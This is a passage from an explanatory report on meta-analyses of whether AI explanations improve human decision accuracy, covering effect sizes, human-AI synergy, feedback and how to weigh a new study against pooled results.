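Haag's analysis is also much larger, with 7,706 participants in the comparison with AI-only support and 4,589 in the comparison with no support:

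| Compared with | Studies included | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | All | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only support | All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI-only support | Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI-only support | High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| AI-only support | All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

A study's risk of bias was rated higher if, for example, it didn't explain how it assigned people to groups, or if it dropped participants afterwards. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to show a larger apparent benefit of explanations over AI-only support, and this trend was statistically significant (P = 0.02). Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but the average benefit is no longer significant without them. Haag rated studies as low risk when their only fault was the lack of a published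 plan, so the low-risk group may still include some selective reporting.

In the comparison with no support, by contrast, the low-risk studies found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). Poor methods therefore don't explain why people do better with AI support, but they may explain part of the small extra benefit of explanations.

Explanation type made no significant difference (P = 0.49). The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was significantly above zero, but the intervals for the other two were wide enough to include a benefit larger than 0.11. Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about similar cases and counterfactuals in medical imaging. However, in the study they consider strongest, which had 118 non-expert participants, counterfactuals did better than heat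 maps on ratings such as trust and satisfaction. Those ratings don't show whether decisions improve.

Haag included only classification tasks, in which each answer is right or wrong, and only studies in which each person used a single display. The first rule excludes estimates such as a baby's age or a dose of insulin. The second avoids carry-over from one display to the next, but it also excludes the studies of neurosurgeons and fraud analysts. Because few professionals are available, researchers often have each one use several displays, so the second rule probably removes many of the most realistic studies.

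Explanations can influence users even when the pooled difference is close to zero, because gains when the advice is right and losses when it is wrong can partly cancel out, as they did with the written rationales in the dermatology trials.

### What a difference of 0.09 means in practice

Multiplying a standardised difference by the standard deviation converts it to percentage points. In the studies that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare explanations with AI-only support, standard deviations were mostly between 5 and 12 points. A difference of 0.09 is therefore about half a point to one point, or at most about one more correct decision in 100. The difference of 0.52 between explanations with predictions and no support is about 3 to 6 points.

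At this effect size, if accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the explanation will be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without it about 52.5% of the time. No difference would be 50%, and an effect size of 0.52 would give about 64%.

Few studies could detect an effect this small. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference d, a study needs roughly 15.7/d² people per group, which is about 1,900 for d = 0.09 and 58 for d = 0.52. Haag's 68 comparisons with AI-only support averaged about 113 people each, so a typical study would be expected to find "no significant difference" whether explanations have this small benefit or none.

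A lender that reviews 100,000 applications a year might value 500 to 1,000 more correct decisions, as long as the explanations didn't slow its staff down. SHAP and TreeInterpreter added roughly 15 seconds per case for the fraud analysts. At that rate, reading the explanations would take the lender's staff more than 400 hours a year.

### Whether people and AI beat the better of the two

A person using AI can do better than a person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers use the term "human-AI synergy" only when the combination beats both. In the earlier example of 100 patients, nurses given the prediction and explanation judged ten more patients correctly than they did alone, but no more than the AI did alone, so there was no synergy.

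Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. The two analyses cover almost entirely different studies but reached similar averages:

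| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The estimated gains over people alone may be somewhat too high, because both analyses found signs that small studies reported bigger gains. The 2026 estimate for synergy uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone.

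In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

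The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations on synergy or on the gain over people alone. In the 2026 analysis, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (P = 0.002). This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gains, because the comparison is between different studies, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The comparison also isn't with AI-only support. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and describe these analyses as exploratory.

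Decisions may be more accurate if people don't see the AI's advice at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. In a re-analysis of existing data, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers. A hospital could use the procedure for reading scans, but would need a second reader for every disagreement.

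### Explanations with and without feedback

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back through its 74 papers. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and didn't tell participants the right answers. Only ten of the 74 gave outcome feedback, meaning that people learned the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without it:

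| | Results pooled | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In studies without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This is plausible because a nurse who learns from feedback that alerts based on fast breathing are often false can doubt an alert when its explanation mentions fast breathing. Without feedback, the same explanation may only make the alert more convincing.

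The evidence is thin, however. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the 24 results behind it come from at most ten papers. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may also have differed from the rest in other respects. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave feedback and also chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which leaves more room for synergy. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, but such adjustments can't rule out several differences acting together.

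This would be easy to test directly by randomly assigning nurses to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. Past cases would suit such a study because their outcomes are already known. Even if feedback helped in the study, a hospital would still need a way to provide it at work.

### How large single results fit a small average

A confidence interval shows how precisely a meta-analysis has estimated the average effect. A prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new setting is likely to lie, and it is usually much wider. Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval for AI support with explanations, compared with AI support alone, ran from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the effect in a new setting would likely fall between about 6 points worse and 7 points better. Some displays may therefore help and others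 harm, even though the average effect is near zero.

Haag's larger set of studies suggests that big effects are unusual. Chance could not explain about half the variation between its results, but that share fell to 15% when Haag removed five extreme estimates, and the average barely moved (0.10). Removing the most extreme results will always make the rest look more alike, so the drop doesn't prove that those five were due to chance.

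Some of the large effects in small trials are probably due to chance, because results vary a great deal when groups are small. If the true difference were 0.09 everywhere, about 95% of trials with 20 people per group would have results between −0.53 and 0.71. The experiment with ChatGPT-5's explanations had groups of that size. Its 24-point gain looks too large to be due to chance alone, but a repeat would probably show a smaller gain.

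The effect of explanations also depends on the task. In the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations helped with fake hotel reviews but added little on beer and book reviews, so an average of the two results would not accurately describe either.

The gain also depends on how accurate the AI is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable change in how often they overrode wrong advice. The AI was right for 75% of the cars, and overall accuracy rose by about 3 points. If the AI had been right for half of them and people had responded in the same way, the gain would have been about 1 point.

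Grouping explanations by type can hide differences in format. A bar chart and a sentence that present the same attributions both count as feature attribution. Written explanations vary too. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with persuasive ones. One format can also beat another without beating the prediction alone. The X-ray experiment with boxes and comparison images did not test the prediction alone.

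### Checking a new result

Suppose a company reports that nurses assessed 84% of patients correctly with its explanations and 70% without any support. A hospital should first ask how often nurses were correct with the prediction alone. If they were correct for 78% of patients, the explanations added 6 percentage points, not 14. The hospital should also ask for separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong.

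The hospital can then combine the result with earlier studies. With 40 nurses in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standardised difference is 0.6 and v is about 2/40 = 0.05. A reasonable estimate of the true effect is

pooled average + [τ² / (τ² + v)] × (new result − pooled average)

Schemmer and colleagues' pooled average effect is 0.07, and their between-study variance, τ², is also about 0.07. With these values, the estimated effect is 0.07 + 0.58 × 0.53 = 0.38, or about 4 points instead of 6. With only ten nurses per group, the sampling variance, v, would be 0.2 and the estimate would fall to about 2 points.

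This estimate is rough because τ² is uncertain. Across Schemmer and colleagues' confidence interval for τ² (0.01 to 0.54), the estimate for the larger trial ranges from 1.6 to 5.6 points. Their pooled average also comes from tasks such as recognising dog breeds and toxic comments, which have little in common with work on a hospital ward. If several trials with nurses existed, the hospital should use their average instead.
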